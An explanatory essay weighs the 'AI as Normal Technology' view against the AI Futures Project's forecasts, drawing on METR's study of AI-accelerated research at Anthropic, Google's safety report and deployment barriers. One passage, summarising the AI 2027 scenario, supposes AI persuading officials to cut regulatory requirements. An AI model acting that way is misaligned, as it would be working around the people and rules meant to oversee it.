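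Engineering caused much more of the delay for some past technologies than for others. Engineering accounts for most of the 34 years between the first self-driving demonstration and a public driverless service. AT&T had a working template for converting a telephone exchange by 1919, and most of the delay came afterwards. AI that did the engineering would have helped the car developers far more than it would have helped AT&T.

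### Which of these jobs AI does now

AI is furthest along with the coding part of deployment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated about 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Agents and engineers had also completed a complicated migration (moving a program to a new system or language) six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, as Jacobs reported in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Agents are now helping Google rewrite programs of more than 800,000 lines in a newer language, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. This matters for deployment because old software is one of the main things that slow down insurers and banks. But Google chose its own example, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) notes that such time savings are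 almost impossible to check.

Anthropic says Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the example mostly shows that AI makes it practical to do maintenance that would otherwise be neglected, which could matter a lot to firms with old systems.

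Checking the code is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past failures of its chat service and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

There is less evidence that AI can learn a firm's procedures. It can read manuals and old files, but none of the models in Epoch AI's latest test met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. An agent could ask claims adjusters about what nobody has written down, but adjusters who expected it to replace them would have little reason to answer.

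Learning to use AI well still takes time, even with AI's help. A chatbot can explain its own features, but people also have to find out which parts of their work to give it. Narayanan, who studies agents, said in *What will be left for us to work on* that he spends about ten hours a week learning and trying out new ways of working with them, but few claims adjusters have that much time to spare. Better products can remove some of the need for training, as GPT-5 did when it started choosing between models for its users.

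AI companies' heavy spending on forward-deployed engineers also suggests that AI can't yet install itself.

### Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project is the best-known group that expects the change to take years rather than decades. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024, and its members include Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In it, AI takes over programming at an AI company, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027.

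Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the scenario, set out the AI Futures Project's objections to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the most aggressive adopters set the speed at which a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can use software that predicts sepsis, but doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for the hospital. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which matched what Alexander had seen among his colleagues. People can put a language model to work themselves because they can talk to it much as they would to an assistant.

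This is a good answer to the claim that safety worries keep AI out of important decisions, but a weaker one on economic effects. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan may choose a better treatment, but still sees the same number of patients. To treat more of them, the hospital would have to change its schedules, staffing and rules on who is responsible for mistakes, which doctors can't do privately.

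The group considers AI companies, the government and the armed forces the most important adopters, so its argument doesn't depend on hospitals. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation of how they use it internally. If AI speeds up their research, they get better AI, which speeds up the research again. The group expected this loop to begin within two to ten years of mid-2025, and to produce AI capable enough to overcome many of the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucratic requirements.

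Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automation in AI research would probably increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that a continuous increase can still become very fast.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside study of this loop on 5 November 2026, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the company's index of benchmark results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

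METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

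In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported much larger gains, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the way it framed its questions (METR, 2026). Even if the figure were right, the overall effect could be modest. Making 45% of the work 12 times faster would make the whole only 1.7 times faster, because the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, would still take as long as before.

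The estimate of overall progress has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI also improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing this evidence would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

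METR doesn't accept payment for such work, and its staff had not expected so much acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both points make the finding more credible.

### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's report, which was its most important piece of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They defined this as the point at which an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

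They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each benchmark gain on programming speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
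| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them all draw heavily on the same year at Anthropic, so every date would be wrong if the company's recent acceleration was temporary. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They kept using the model after it failed this important test by selecting the few runs that happened to match METR's estimate.

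Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, while the group's model put superintelligence in 2034 (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise forecasts often as new evidence arrives, but a forecast that has moved by years within twelve months could do so again.

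Some people accept METR's findings but not the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. AI "able to automate all white-collar work" could exist while most offices still ran as they had the year before.

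### Evidence from inside Google

Three weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development among its main findings. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives the details. The company interviewed 12 senior staff and tracked its own index of 92 benchmarks. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong.

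Google's data are closer to Anthropic's than the conclusion suggests. Its index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is 30% faster, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Google DeepMind found that the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but the pace may still have increased. The company attributed the high score of its new Argon model to more computing power and investment.

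The share of code changes that agents handled entirely by themselves also grew, from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would pass 50% around the end of 2027 if it kept growing by the same percentage every five months, or in about spring 2030 if it kept growing by the same number of percentage points.

Another example from Google shows why automating one part of the research can have little effect on the whole. An AI system called AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, but this shortened the total training time by only about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The calculation must have originally taken up only about 5% of the training time.

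Six weeks after Google's safety report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps people develop its successors, had contributed to the company's faster progress. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he still considered human oversight essential. Google had released newer models since Argon, including Neon in November, so the safety report may be out of date.

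The two statements also had different purposes. Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a financial newspaper in a year when Google's parent company expected to spend about $205 billion, largely on AI, and investors were worried about the cost. A company writing a safety report has the opposite incentive, to understate acceleration, because a finding that it is rapid could oblige the company to take precautions. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures, so Google's measurements deserve more weight than his remark, but no outside group has checked those measurements as METR checked Anthropic's.

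### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan argues that self-improving AI would leave most of the obstacles in place, including clinical trials, restrictive laws, unwritten professional knowledge and a lack of trust. In his keynote, he predicted that companies could achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the laboratory without immediately putting anyone out of work.

He also thinks people use the term to mean very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests hundreds of small changes to its own design, and software tests them and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have had tools like this for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI systems. Narayanan expects AI to improve quickly at the parts of research that software can check, such as making a model faster, and slowly at the parts that need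 judgement.

Anthropic's figures fit this distinction so far. When the company asked its models to make training code run as fast as possible, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year. But METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

The weakness in Narayanan's answer is that some of these obstacles may lie inside the laboratory. Self-improving AI might lead sooner to a model that is more reliable or learns on the job. This may be why Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. Trials, laws and much of the difficulty of earning trust would remain as obstacles.

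The AI Futures Project disputes even the limit on trials. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so it sees no reason why an AI should always need decades of experience on real roads. But however quickly the software learned to drive safely, proving that it had would still take hundreds of millions of miles. Regulators could accept less evidence, as they do when they give a teenager a licence after a short test. They have been reluctant to do that for machines, because the same fault can affect every car in the fleet.

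Many AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is hard to take literally, because machines that were better than people at every task would also be better at installing machines. The researchers would have to expect laws or preferences to delay their use for most of a lifetime. The wording of such questions can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

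### Digital work, physical work and competition

Narayanan's answer is weakest for self-contained digital work with few legal restrictions. A firm that needs an illustration or a small program doesn't have to run a trial, ask a regulator or reorganise. It can give the job to an agent as it would to a freelancer. The best agent already succeeds at about two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Firms could adopt AI for this kind of work within months of a good enough model becoming available.

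Translation is a useful precedent because it is digital and mostly unregulated. According to Narayanan, AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is almost no limit to how much people could translate. This is evidence against rapid job losses but much weaker evidence of slow diffusion, since people now routinely translate web pages and messages that nobody would have paid a translator for.

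Digital work inside a large organisation is harder to change. AI companies should be close to the best case, because their staff understand the technology and their work is nearly all digital. Yet the estimate derived from METR's report is that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by late 2026. A bank with decades-old systems and several regulators would probably gain less from the same models.

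The answer is much stronger for physical work, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that robots and factories face more barriers. Software can be distributed worldwide in a day, but each robot has to be built. If factories made 100,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would take ten years to reach about 100 million robots a year, slightly more than the number of cars and lorries the world now produces. AI could help design the factories, and doubling output every six months would shorten this to five years, but the builders would still need sites, machinery and electricity.

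Competition could speed up both kinds of work, because slow firms might lose their customers. The pressure on them depends on how much AI lowers prices. If handling claims costs an insurer 10% of what customers pay, an insurer that halves this cost can cut a $1,000 policy by $50, and only some customers would switch for that. A call centre spends most of its money on digital work, so a rival could cut its prices by half, and slow firms might not last more than a few years. Tax offices have no rivals and many hospitals have few, so they face less of this pressure.

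Governments can also decide how much of this competition to allow. Narayanan wants policy to prevent a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people, which he considers unacceptable even if the AI behaves well. In September 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by members of both camps. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrived, meaning roughly AI that can match the full range of human mental abilities. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This suggests that much of their disagreement about the economy is about how soon strong AGI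 will arrive. Their agreement leaves open how long deployment would then take.

Both camps expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and thought its spread through the economy was generally good. They opposed giving AI control of critical systems while nobody knows how to make sure it does what people intend. They also wanted governments to watch for an intelligence explosion in which a company secretly automates its own research.

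In the joint essay, both camps expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, so high scores alone don't favour either of them. They also accepted that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s. If agents in 2029 can win mathematics prizes but still botch ordinary office errands, events will have gone much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

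Narayanan's group is preparing a more direct test of self-improvement. The group will give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that people have already worked on for months without yet publishing their work. Those people will judge the results. The problems are fairly open-ended, so the agents will need judgement as well as coding skill. Good results would count against Narayanan's view that AI is still far from human creativity.

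The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will have failed if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and developers haven't deliberately slowed down. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because the definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on whether a company would rather give up its human researchers or its AI, and no company has to make that choice.

Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that would be easier to observe. They would revise long timelines if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. They consulted Kokotajlo and Narayanan, but neither has committed to these thresholds. The first may be close, since Anthropic expects its models to handle week-long tasks in 2027. The second looks further away, at least at Google, where people still contribute to about 88% of code changes.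 Both signs would show how fast AI research is changing, but observing a business such as an insurer's claims department would be a better way to find out whether AI can do the deployment work itself.
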